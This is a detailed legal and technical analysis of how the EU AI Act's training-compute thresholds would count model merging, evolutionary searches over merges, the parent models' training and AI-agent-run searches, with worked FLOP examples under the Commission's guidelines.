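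The formula covers only equal mixing weights and average loss, so tuning the weights could still bring gains, as Khalifa and colleagues found, and particular skills could change more. It also assumes that every specialist is relevant. Akiba and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant ones by adding models for unrelated languages and for biomedicine to their three parents. Accuracy fell from 50.0 percent with no extra models to 48.4 percent with four and 40.8 percent with eight. The algorithm could in principle have kept the original score by giving the extra models weights near zero, but with eight of them it had to choose 22 settings instead of six and did not find that solution.

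How long the parents train also affects the merge. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned small Qwen 3.5 models into specialists in five subjects. They found how much training each specialist needed to do best on new text from its own subject, then saved checkpoints at between a quarter and five times that amount. Training beyond that amount normally makes a specialist worse on new text, because it starts to memorise its training examples.

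Simple averaging worked best with specialists trained for a quarter to three quarters of the usual time. It lost 14 to 23 percentage points when the specialists were trained for five times as long as usual. TIES, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts of sign, did best with specialists trained for 1.5 to 5 times as long as usual, and gained 2.5 to 8.7 points from the extra training. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that TIES removes much of what is peculiar to each overtrained specialist before averaging the rest.

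The evidence for this is still limited. It comes from models of at most 4 billion weights, and fine-tuning each specialist changed only a small set of added weights. Kozodoi and colleagues note that Horoi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for TIES on two older kinds of model. If the result holds, some of the benefit of a better merge would come from ordinary training. Training every specialist three times as long triples its fine-tuning compute, all of which is included in 6ND.

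### How selection overfits the test

Any search that keeps the highest score favours lucky candidates. Suppose 1,000 merged models all have a true accuracy of 50 percent, and each is tested on 1,000 problems. A typical score will differ from 50 percent by about 1.6 points. If the models' errors are independent, the best score will be about 5 points too high. With 70 million candidates, it would be about 9 points too high. Merges of the same parents tend to fail on the same problems, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of candidates.

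Akiba and colleagues measured the winner on 250 separate problems, so their reported 52.0 percent is free of this bias. Khalifa and colleagues chose the winner using the same benchmark scores they used to report its improvement, so some of the gain of 0.6 to 2.0 points could be luck. Their two additional benchmarks provide a partial check.

In the MERGE3 experiments, the final test problems were also separate from those the candidates answered. But the parent models had answered the full set, and the method used their results to predict how well each candidate would do on the problems it had not answered, so information about the test problems could have influenced the search indirectly. The researchers did check whether the gains came only from teaching a model the expected answer format. They merged an Italian model with itself and searched over the settings. Accuracy fell from 32 to 23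 percent, so fitting the format did not explain the gains. However, merging the Italian model with a mathematics model raised accuracy to only 34 percent, a much smaller gain than in the other languages.

Public leaderboards carry a greater risk of overfitting, because many people test merges on the same published problems. One experiment, Automerger, picks two random models from the top 20 of a leaderboard, merges them and submits the result. A successful merge can become a parent of later merges. Akiba and colleagues predict that this will produce models that overfit the leaderboard's tests. No single developer chooses or pays for all the candidates in this search.

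### What 10^25 FLOP would pay for

The published searches are tiny compared with the legal thresholds:

| Search | Candidates | Approximate test compute | Factor needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mencattini and colleagues, 100 problems | 175 | 7.7 × 10^16 | 130 million |
| Akiba and colleagues, mixing weights | 1,000 | 4 × 10^18 | 2.5 million |
| Khalifa and colleagues, two benchmarks | 50 | 5 × 10^18 | 2 million |
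| Akiba and colleagues, layers | 12,800 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 700,000 |

The figure for Khalifa and colleagues assumes 500 tokens per answer. The figure for the layer search assumes that each candidate had 10 billion weights and answered one batch of 200 problems at 270 tokens each.

The searches also used much less compute than training their parents. The Japanese parent's further training on 100 billion tokens took about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The search over mixing weights used a thousandth of that, and MERGE3, which used the same Japanese parent, used about 1/55,000. Neither comparison includes the original training of the base model. For a model as large as Cohere's, pre-training on 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 250,000 times as much as Cohere's search.

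A search uses more compute when the models are larger or the tests are longer. Running a model with 70 billion weights takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a test of one million tokens takes 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. 10^25 FLOP would be enough to test about 70 million candidates this way.

A million tokens is enough for 1,000 short mathematics problems, but not for a serious test of a model that reasons at length. If a candidate answers 2,000 problems and writes 40,000 tokens for each, the test takes 80 million tokens, or 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP is enough to test about 900,000 candidates. At that length, attention adds roughly 40 percent to the compute for a model of width 8,192, which is typical for this size, and this reduces the number to about 630,000. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would allow ten times as many candidates in each case.

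Few developers would have reason to test that many merges. If the candidates' true abilities follow a bell curve and the search draws them at random, the best of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 70 million about 5.6. Even with a perfect test of ability, the larger search would use 70,000 times as much compute for less than twice the gain. An evolutionary algorithm can do better than random draws because it uses the results of earlier rounds, but with only six settings to adjust, further rounds will soon add little. The same 10^25 FLOP would also be enough for an entire large training run.

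### Which searches could become large

Long tests are the most likely reason for a search to use a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues, who were studying merging and not looking for one winner, report scoring 30 million tokens per subject. At that rate, scoring one merge of models with 72 billion weights on all nine subjects would take about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP, ten times as much as the whole Sakana search over mixing weights. Scoring all 10,506 merges would still have taken only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP if every one had been that large. Tests in which a model works on software or research tasks for hours could need far more tokens per candidate.

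More settings also allow a larger search. With five specialists, eight checkpoints of each and one merging method, there are 8^5, or 32,768, possible combinations. If each merged model has 70 billion weights and is tested on a million tokens, testing them all would take about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is a thousand times more than the Sakana search used, but still less than 1/2,000 of 10^25 FLOP.

The evolution strategies described earlier search over far more settings, because they treat every weight as one. CMA-ES cannot do this directly, because its table of how each pair of settings varies together would grow from 36 entries for six settings to about 5 × 10^19 for 7 billion. An evolution strategy for a whole language model therefore needs a simpler description of the distribution, such as the same amount of random change for every weight. Each test then gives little information about which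 way billions of weights should move, so the method may need many copies in each of many rounds. With 1,000 copies of a 70-billion-weight model per round, 1,000 rounds and a million test tokens per copy, the total would be 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. With 80 million tokens per copy, it would be 1.1 × 10^25, which would exceed the EU threshold if the law counted it.

In the simplest version, which has only one round, a developer makes many copies of a pretrained model, changes each at random, and keeps the one with the best score. Returns diminish as rapidly as in a random search over merges, because no copy builds on the results of the others. A developer has more reason to keep using compute on an evolution strategy, because each round starts from the improvements of the last, as in ordinary training.

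A search could also use a lot of compute if it trains its candidates before testing them. Training a 70-billion-weight model on a further billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, as much as testing 3,000 candidates of that size on a million tokens each without further training. About 24,000 such training runs would take 10^25 FLOP.

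## How is the training compute of the parent models added up?

Published searches use so little compute that a merged model's total depends almost entirely on the training of its parents. The parents of a good merge usually descend from one base model, so each parent's total includes that model's training. A regulator could add up the parents' full totals, counting the shared training more than once. It could also count the shared training once and add the training unique to each parent, or use only the largest parent's total.

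### Three totals for the same merge

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes four copies, and trains each copy on a different subject with another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The training compute of each copy is then 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25. The developer merges the four copies into one model.

| Method | Calculation | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
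| Full totals | 4 × (8 × 10^24 + 6 × 10^23) | 3.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Base once | 8 × 10^24 + 4 × (6 × 10^23) | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Largest parent | 8 × 10^24 + 6 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^24 | No |

Counting the base once gives the number of operations that the developer's chips performed. Adding the parents' full totals counts the pre-training four times, which overstates the compute by 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting only the largest parent leaves out 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training that helped shape the released weights.

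The number of parents also matters. If the full totals of all parents are added, merging just two of the specialists gives 1.7 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. If the base is counted once, three specialists come to 9.8 × 10^24, and adding the fourth takes the model over the threshold. If only the largest parent counts, merging specialists like these never takes the model over the threshold, however many are used. If one parent is already above the threshold, the merged model is above it under all three methods.

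### What the Joint Research Centre study recommends

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend different methods for different ways of building a model. The last column below applies their advice to the base model in the first row and to the four specialists in the other rows.

| Construction | What to count | Result in the example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging checkpoints from one training run | Each part of the run once | 8 × 10^24 |
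| Merging specialists | Shared base once, plus each specialist's own training | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Assembling existing models into a mixture of experts | Largest model only | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Using separate models as an ensemble | Each model separately | 8.6 × 10^24 each |

Checkpoint averaging is the easiest case, because each checkpoint in a run includes all the training of the one before it. If the developer averages copies of the base model saved after 6, 7 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, adding their totals gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the run used only 8 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues regard checkpoint averaging as ordinary training with occasional averaging, and count its compute that way.

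They include the specialists' training because merging produces a new set of weights. They reject adding up the parents' full totals because merging brings diminishing returns, so the sum would overstate the gain in capability. The sum would also count the shared base more than once, although the developer trained it only once.

They suggest that when a developer combines ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts, the total should count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They compare this to an ensemble, which they argue typically has no abilities beyond those of its members. If no member matches the most advanced models, the ensemble probably won't either. They think a mixture of experts built from existing models also draws mainly on abilities those models already have.

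Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can undercount. A developer could "hide" compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For example, a merge of one model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and nine unrelated models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although training them took 8.1 × 10^25. They know of no evidence that this would become common or use compute efficiently, so they prefer the largest-model rule as the practical default. They say regulators may have to add up the compute of all the constituent models if developers start to exploit the rule.

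The analogy with ensembles is not very close, because ensembling leaves the member models unchanged, while developers often train an assembled mixture further so that its parts work together. This joint training would also count, but in the example it would have to exceed 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice one specialist's further training, to bring the model over the threshold.

The largest-model rule also fits poorly with the study's other recommendations. The same four specialists are above the threshold when merged and below it when combined as a mixture of experts, although the mixture can keep their weights separate and so probably preserves more of what each learned. When a developer joins separately trained text and image models, the study adds up their compute in full. It is unclear why an image model should add to the total when a second language model does not.

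The Frontier Model Forum takes the opposite view of mixtures that receive joint training. If a developer combines independently trained models and then trains the result, the Forum treats it as one model and counts all the computation. Models that have never been trained together, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter, count separately. These principles don't clearly cover a merge with no later training, because the merged model hasn't been trained as a whole but no longer contains separate models to report.

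### Paragraph 121 of the Commission's guidelines

In paragraph 121 of its guidelines, the European Commission says that when developers merge or average weights, or start from existing weights, "the training compute used to train the combined model weights should be included". It does not say whether the compute for a shared base model counts once or once for each parent, and it gives no worked example.

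Counting the base once fits the rest of the guidelines better. As a general rule, the Commission says developers should account for all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. In the example, pre-training contributed 8 × 10^24 FLOP, no matter how many copies the developer then made. The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it lists merging among the techniques that make separate models hard to tell apart. On that view, the base, the specialists and the merge are stages of a single model, which had only one pre-training run. This argument applies only to a developer's own merges, because the Commission has different rules for a company that modifies someone else's model.

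The largest-parent method is harder to reconcile with paragraph 121 because weights from all four specialists go into the merge. The total under the guidelines is therefore most likely 1.04 × 10^25, which would create a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed including the compute used to train "the original models", with mixture of experts as its main example. The final guidelines refer instead to "combined model weights" and give merging and averaging as examples. This wording is easier to read as counting each operation once than the draft, which suggested adding up compute model by model. Mixtures of experts probably still fall under paragraph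 121, because they integrate existing weights. If so, the Commission counts every constituent model, whereas Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, even though the Commission took advice from the expert group that produced their study.

Paragraph 121 also leaves open how much a parent has to contribute for its compute to count. If the search gives the fourth specialist a mixing weight of 0.01, its 6 × 10^23 FLOP still seem to count in full, which raises the total from 9.8 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. At a mixing weight of zero, they would not count at all. Scaling each parent's compute by its mixing weight would remove this jump, but mixing weights need not add up to 1. In the best recipe from the Sakana experiment, they added up to nearly 2, so scaling would have almost doubled the count.

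The Commission treats distillation differently. When a new model learns from the outputs of existing ones, developers need not count the compute that trained the existing models. Suppose that instead of merging the specialists, the developer in the example uses their outputs to train a fresh copy of the base with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The total would be 8 × 10^24 for the base, 6 × 10^23 for the new training, and perhaps 2 × 10^23 for the specialists' forward passes, or 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The specialists' own training would not be counted, even though the new model learned from its results.

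### Does adding up the parents overstate the gain?

Erben and colleagues object that compute adds up faster than capability. The merging experiments support this, since each additional specialist tended to contribute less. How much summing the parents' compute overstates the gain in capability depends on how much training the parents share. Erben and colleagues also worry that a threshold could discourage research into a useful technique.

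In the example, counting the base once gives a total 21 percent higher than a single specialist's. Even if merging added nothing, this overstatement would be smaller than the average 1.4-fold gap between the two standard ways of estimating training compute. Adding the parents' full totals would make the merge appear to have used four times as much compute as a single specialist. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject full totals, but a weak reason to reject counting the base once.

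Suppose the developer had instead trained one model on all four subjects in turn, using the same amount of compute for each. The total would have been 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and all of it would count under any of the three methods. For the merged model, counting only the largest parent would reduce the total by 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP just because the developer trained on the four subjects in parallel. The merged model may be weaker, because averaging cancels part of what each specialist learned, but compute thresholds don't adjust for inefficient training. A developer who trains on poor data also has to count every operation.

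The objection is stronger when the parents have no base in common. Adding their full totals then gives the same result as counting shared training once, so two unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each come to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Averaging unrelated models often produces a model worse than either, and then the sum is almost no guide to capability, but developers have little reason to release a failed merge. Unrelated models are better suited to a mixture of experts or a system that handles both text and images, where they can keep more of their original abilities. The largest-parent method can also leave out the most compute in these cases.

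A developer that thinks the total is misleading can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, using benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its legal obligations continue while the Commission decides. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so the method of addition still matters. The merge in the example would be 4 percent above the threshold if the base model's compute is counted once, but more than three times the threshold if the parents' full totals are added.

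No similar procedure corrects an undercount. If a merge falls below the threshold because the method left out some of its parents' training, the developer may have no compute figure to report to the Commission, which would have to find out about the model in some other way and designate it.

### When a parent's compute is unknown

A developer who merges other people's models may not know how much compute went into them. A downloaded model's files show how many weights it has, but not how many tokens its maker trained it on. Suppose the base in the example has 70 billion weights and its maker has published no token count. If a reasonable guess is 10 to 20 trillion tokens, 6ND gives between 4.2 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the four specialists' further training gives between 6.6 × 10^24 and 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, so the merged model could be above or below the threshold.

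To count shared training only once, a developer also has to know how the parents are related. Suppose two of the specialists began as one model, which received 5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training before the developer split it in two and gave each copy another 10^23. Each specialist has 6 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, but 5 × 10^23 of that is shared. Someone who did not know the history would count the shared part twice and get a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the correct 9.9 × 10^24. The history is harder to trace when a parent is itself a merge, as many models on public leaderboards are. The largest-parent method requires much less information, since a developer only has to know the largest total and be sure that no other parent exceeds it.

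A missing figure does not matter if the known training compute already exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, a rough limit on the missing figure may be enough. For example, if the developer knows everything except the compute used for the fourth specialist's further training, the known total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the full total exceeds the threshold only if the missing training took more than 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

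The Commission gives no default figure for an unknown parent, so its usual 30 percent margin applies. In the example with the unknown token count, the middle of the range is 8.7 × 10^24, and both ends are within 30 percent of it. A developer could therefore report this figure in good faith without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The Commission does have a fallback for downstream modifiers, who change a model that someone else developed. A modifier normally becomes the provider of the new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For one of the specialists in the example, a third is about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, and the original is not classed as posing systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which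 is about 86 times lower.

It is unclear how this test applies to an outsider who merges all four specialists. If one of them is the original model and the merge is the modification, the modification could include only the merging arithmetic, which takes almost no compute, or also the further training of the other three, at 1.8 × 10^24. The larger figure is below the normal limit but far above the fallback, so the outsider could become a provider simply because the original developer kept its compute figure secret.

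The AI Office's draft guidelines had a separate rule, absent from the final version, for original models below the systemic-risk threshold. Under this rule, the systemic-risk duties applied if the compute of the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original model's compute. If the other specialists' training counted as part of the modification, the rule would have covered the merge in the example, which totals 1.04 × 10^25.

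Even a published figure may be wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the threshold regimes it examines rely on self-reported compute figures. None of these regimes has an independent technical way to check the figures or to confirm that developers have disclosed all the relevant training runs. If a developer merges other people's models and adds up their reported compute, the total will include any errors in those reports.

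Another option is to leave out some parents. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute a project uses except the compute behind open resources that already existed. If the base in the example were an open model and the developer trained the four specialists itself, the count would be 2.4 × 10^24. If all five models were open, the parents would add nothing. This method would spare developers from estimating the compute of other people's training runs, and it measures the compute the project itself used. It is less suitable for identifying capable models, because the merged model has the same weights, and so the same abilities, whoever trained its parents.

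## Does European Union law count the compute spent on search?

EU law probably counts the compute spent on tests that decide which weights a developer releases, but no official text settles this. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer later discards, which supports counting a search, but it also lets developers leave out model evaluations, which supports the opposite. Both rules concern the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A narrower definition of training compute applies to smaller models, and a separate legal test applies to anyone who merges other people's models.

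### The Act and its recital

Article 51(2), which sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, is the binding rule. It applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training but does not list which operations count as training. Running a merged model on test questions adjusts no weights, so the article on its own gives little reason to count the compute spent on search.

Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles but which cannot override them. Under Recital 111, cumulative compute includes the compute used for any activity or method meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". The recital gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. Generating synthetic data means running a model to write training data, which can be done entirely with forward passes, so lawmakers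 did not limit the count to passes that calculate gradients. The test is the purpose of the compute, and developers run evolutionary searches over merges to get a more capable model.

If a developer trained the parents itself from one base, the European Commission would regard the base, the candidates and the winner as versions of one model. The developer could still object that the search does not enhance "the model", because the winning merge does not exist until the search produces it, but this objection would be weak. In answers published on its AI Act Service Desk, the Commission says it chose this broad view for legal certainty, because nobody can yet say which changes are large enough to make a new model.

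It is less clear how the recital's phrase "prior to deployment" applies to updates. Suppose a developer releases a model, spends six months searching over merges of its checkpoints, and releases the best one as an update. If the update counts as the same model, the search took place after deployment, and the recital seems not to cover it. Yet the Commission asks developers who expect to stay below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. That request makes sense only if compute spent after release can count. The simplest way to reconcile the recital with this request is to treat the release of each version as a separate deployment.

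### Two definitions of training compute

The guidelines have the least authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them. In May 2026 the Commission's publication page still offered only the July 2025 version. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, which is probably a misprint, as the day and month match the original. Some cross-references in the July 2025 text are up to three numbers too low, apparently because three bullet points have their own paragraph numbers. For example, the text refers to "paragraph 115" for the meaning of training compute, which is in paragraph 118.

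Under paragraph 118, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model" for a general-purpose model without systemic risk, but counts the cumulative amount for a model with systemic risk. It also uses the cumulative amount to decide whether to classify a model as having systemic risk, so every developer whose model is near 10^25 FLOP needs the larger figure.

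The narrow definition matters mainly for a lower threshold. The European Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion weights on 2.3 trillion tokens, using 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and then runs an unusually large search that uses another 5 × 10^21. The cumulative total is 1.02 × 10^23 FLOP, but if the tests do not directly contribute to parameter updates, the compute counted toward this threshold stays at 9.7 × 10^22. In its Service Desk answers, the Commission blurs the distinction by describing both thresholds as amounts of cumulative compute, but this is probably loose wording and not a change of policy.

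The table applies both definitions to the four items of compute in the opening example, assuming that one developer did all the work.

| Item | Parameter updates only | Cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parents | Counts | Counts |
| Testing the candidates | Probably does not count | Disputed, but probably counts |
| Training candidates that are later rejected | Probably does not count | Disputed |
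| Final weight arithmetic | Counts, but is negligible | Counts, but is negligible |

Under the narrow definition, whether search compute counts depends largely on the word "directly". In an evolution strategy, every test score is used to calculate the weight updates, so the forward passes that produce the scores should count. A developer who picks the best of twenty saved checkpoints updates no parameters, so the tests should not count. A search over merging recipes falls between these cases, because the scores adjust a handful of settings that then determine billions of weights. It is more natural to say that the merging arithmetic updates the weights and the tests help the developer choose which arithmetic to use, though the tests' contribution could also be called direct.

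### Does a test that selects the weights count?

Under the cumulative definition, the argument for counting search compute starts from the Commission's general rule in paragraph 119 that developers should account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. In the Sakana experiment, the researchers could not have found the winning merge without about a million test answers, so the compute used to generate them contributed to its capabilities in any ordinary sense.

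The closest comparison is in paragraph 120, which covers non-public synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to select the 10. A search that tests 1,000 merges and keeps one follows the same pattern, because the developer needed to test the other 999 to select it.

However, the comparison is inexact, because the forward passes in the Commission's example generate the samples that the developer goes on to use, while those in a search over merges only score candidates made by simple arithmetic. A closer match would be the compute spent on judging the 100 samples, for instance by running a reward model (a model that grades answers). The Commission does not mention that compute in paragraph 120. In paragraph 122, it lets developers leave out the compute used to train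 a reward model but does not address the compute used to run one.

Still, leaving the tests out would oddly make the count depend on what the developer does with the test answers. Suppose the developer keeps the million answers from the search and fine-tunes the winner on the correct ones. The answers are now non-public synthetic data, so all the forward passes that generated them count, about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, including those that produced wrong answers. If the developer instead deletes the answers and uses only the scores, the same forward passes would not count, although they contributed just as much to the choice of weights.

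The argument against counting rests on paragraph 122, which lists compute that developers need not include. One entry covers "purely diagnostic processes that do not contribute to enhancing model capabilities", with model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as examples. A fitness evaluation is a model evaluation. Developers also test their models constantly, and almost any result could influence a later choice. If every test that did so counted, the exclusion might cover very little.

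The rest of the list also supports this argument. The Commission excludes some compute that clearly improves a model, such as the compute used to train reward models and the parent models in distillation. Compute therefore does not always count just because it contributes to a model's capabilities.

But the Commission excludes the training of reward models unconditionally, whereas it excludes evaluations as examples of processes that are purely diagnostic and do not enhance capabilities. If every evaluation qualified, those conditions would have no purpose. Counting fitness evaluations would still leave safety tests on a finished model, benchmark runs for publication and checks for faults outside the total.

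A workable way to separate the two kinds of test is to ask whether a different score could have led the developer to release different weights. In the Sakana search over mixing weights, the researchers used the 1,069 problems to choose the winner and the 250 separate ones only to measure its performance. In the search over layers, they also used the final test to choose which pairing of source models to report.

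A safety test can also change which weights a developer releases. If the newest checkpoint gives dangerous answers, the developer may go back to an older one. The developer has then used the test to choose weights, but the test's purpose is not to make the model more capable, so recital 111 gives no reason to count it. Tests should count only if a developer uses them to choose weights for their capabilities.

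On balance, the wording favours counting the compute spent evaluating candidate models. The recital makes purpose decisive, the general rule in paragraph 119 covers any contribution to capabilities, and a test used to select a model is not purely diagnostic. But a developer who relied on the words "model evaluations" would have a reasonable defence until the Commission says otherwise. The Commission's later answer on calculating cumulative compute deals with synthetic data and does not mention merging or search.

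Whether search compute counts makes no practical difference for most searches. A developer who notifies the Commission reports the total to two significant figures, and a search of 10^19 FLOP would not change either figure when the total is near 10^25. A search would have to be about 10,000 times larger to matter, and even then only if the developer were close to the threshold. Suppose a developer has used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP on training and then searches over merges with 70 billion weights, testing each on 80 million tokens. If the tests count, the total crosses the threshold at about the 9,000th candidate. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, whereas it would have no duty to notify if the tests did not count.

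### Candidates that a developer trains and then rejects

The Commission always counts fine-tuning compute when the fine-tuning changes the released model. In the opening example, all ten short fine-tuning runs lost to a merge with no further fine-tuning, so they changed only copies that nobody released. This makes it hard to tell whether their compute counts.

The example of 100 samples in paragraph 120 supports counting the training of deleted candidates. The comparison is closer here than it was for tests, because a training run produces a candidate just as a forward pass produces a sample, and the developer then keeps the best. The Commission's broad idea of a model also supports counting this training. If every version that a provider develops from one pre-training run is the same model, then a deleted candidate was a version of the released model, and training it was part of training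 that model.

But that last argument would count too much compute. A company may fine-tune one base model into dozens of separate products, for translation, coding, customer service and so on. Adding up all the fine-tuning would give each product a total that includes work with no effect on it. The general rule in paragraph 119 limits the count to compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and a sensible reading of "the same model" has to stay within that limit.

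The Commission also lets developers leave out failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results they discard. This exclusion may cover rejected runs, because a fine-tuning experiment that produces nothing worth keeping looks very similar. Leaving these runs out would also match the advice of Erben and colleagues on discarded branches.

Under these passages, the amount of compute that counts can depend on how the search turns out. Suppose the ten candidates have 70 billion weights each and train on a billion tokens each, so that each run takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. If one of them wins, the other nine resemble the 90 discarded samples, and all 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP should count. If all ten lose to the untouched merge, they resemble a failed experiment, and none of that compute may count. The developer cannot know the outcome when planning the work, but the Commission expects an estimate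 before the large pre-training run begins.

The recital would treat both outcomes alike, because the developer ran all ten to improve the model. The recital also ranks above the guidelines, but the Commission will enforce its own reading, and its exclusion of failed experiments shows that it does not count every attempt to improve a model. The case for counting is therefore strong when the runs compete directly and the developer picks one, but much weaker when a whole line of work fails.

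### When AI agents run the search

Paragraph 122 also excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are failed experiments in synthetic data generation, and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques.

Suppose a researcher tests twenty merges, notices that the good ones all take their last layers from the mathematics model, and writes a twenty-first recipe by hand. The compute used for the twenty tests falls within the exclusion because they improved the released model only through what the researcher learned. The exclusion does not apply if CMA-ES runs the same tests and uses the scores to generate the next recipe, because no human has learned anything. Both cases use the same amount of compute and may produce the same weights.

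The word "only" also matters when a person is involved. If the researcher releases the best of the twenty models, the tests have provided more than knowledge, because the developer also uses one of the tested models. Otherwise, any developer could describe picking the best candidate as learning which one was best, and the exclusion would cover every search in which a person looked at the scores.

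AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on their own, now do some of the work that the Commission assigned to humans in this paragraph. An agent can read the results of twenty tests, judge which layers matter, and write and run the next recipe. It does what the researcher did, but the lesson is not "learnt by humans", so the guidelines, read literally, bring the compute back into the total.

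AI companies report that their models already do some of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours. These figures cover AI research in general and do not show how much checkpoint search the agents do.

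There are good arguments for treating an agent's lessons like a human's. A better training technique can benefit many later models, whoever discovers it, and any division of the discovery's compute among them would be arbitrary. If agents come to run most of a laboratory's experiments, a literal reading could count much of the laboratory's research compute toward its next model. The developer would then cross the threshold because it had automated its research, even if the model was no more capable than one developed by human researchers.

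On the other hand, human attention limits how much compute a laboratory can turn into improvements, because a research team can study only so many experiments a week. When agents run experiments and act on the results themselves, more compute can lead to more improvement without waiting for a person. This is close to the relationship that justifies counting training compute. The argument is strongest for a closed loop, in which an agent tests candidates, changes the recipe and repeats until it has weights to release. It is weaker for an agent that discovers a general technique and reports it to human colleagues.

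Many real cases will combine automated search with human judgment. For example, an agent may run 500 tests and propose a recipe that a researcher reads and approves. Whether the compute helped "only" through human learning then depends on how much the researcher understood and decided, which an auditor can't determine from a signature on a log. A rule based on whether the test results led directly to the next candidate would be easier to apply than one based on who learned from them.

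A further question is whether the agent's own compute counts. An agent with 100 billion active weights that reads and writes 100 million tokens while managing a search uses about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, five times as much as all the tests in the Sakana search over mixing weights. The nearest rule is for synthetic data, where the European Commission says a developer counts the compute used to generate non-public data but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. By analogy, the agent's forward passes would count toward the new model, but the agent's training would not.

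The Commission is at least following the subject. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that in November 2026 the AI Office included the automation of AI research in a review of technological developments for the Act's Advisory Forum. The Commission has also said that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

### Merging models that other people trained

Someone who merges other people's models has the duties described here only if EU law treats that person as the provider of the resulting model. The Act does not specify which modifications have this effect, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), but the Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses the one-third criterion described earlier as the indicator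 of such a change. When the original model's training compute is unknown, the threshold is normally about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but it rises to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is classed as posing systemic risk.

The Commission made the criterion relative because modifying a model usually means training it on additional data, and the compute needed for a given amount of data grows with the number of weights. This reasoning does not fit merging, which takes the same few operations per weight however much it improves the model. The Sakana search raised the best parent's score by 22 percentage points with about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. For an original model with 7 billion weights and 8 trillion training tokens, a third of the training compute is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 28,000 times what the search used.

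Even that comparison assumes that the tests count as training compute for the modification. The Commission refers those who modify models to paragraph 118 for the meaning of "training compute", which leads to the narrow definition for models without systemic risk. Under that definition, the tests probably would not count, and only the merging arithmetic would.

The European Commission could in principle still find that a merge had significantly changed a model's capabilities, because the guidelines describe the one-third criterion as indicative. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission is firmer, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A reader of that page could reasonably conclude that merging alone never makes them a provider.

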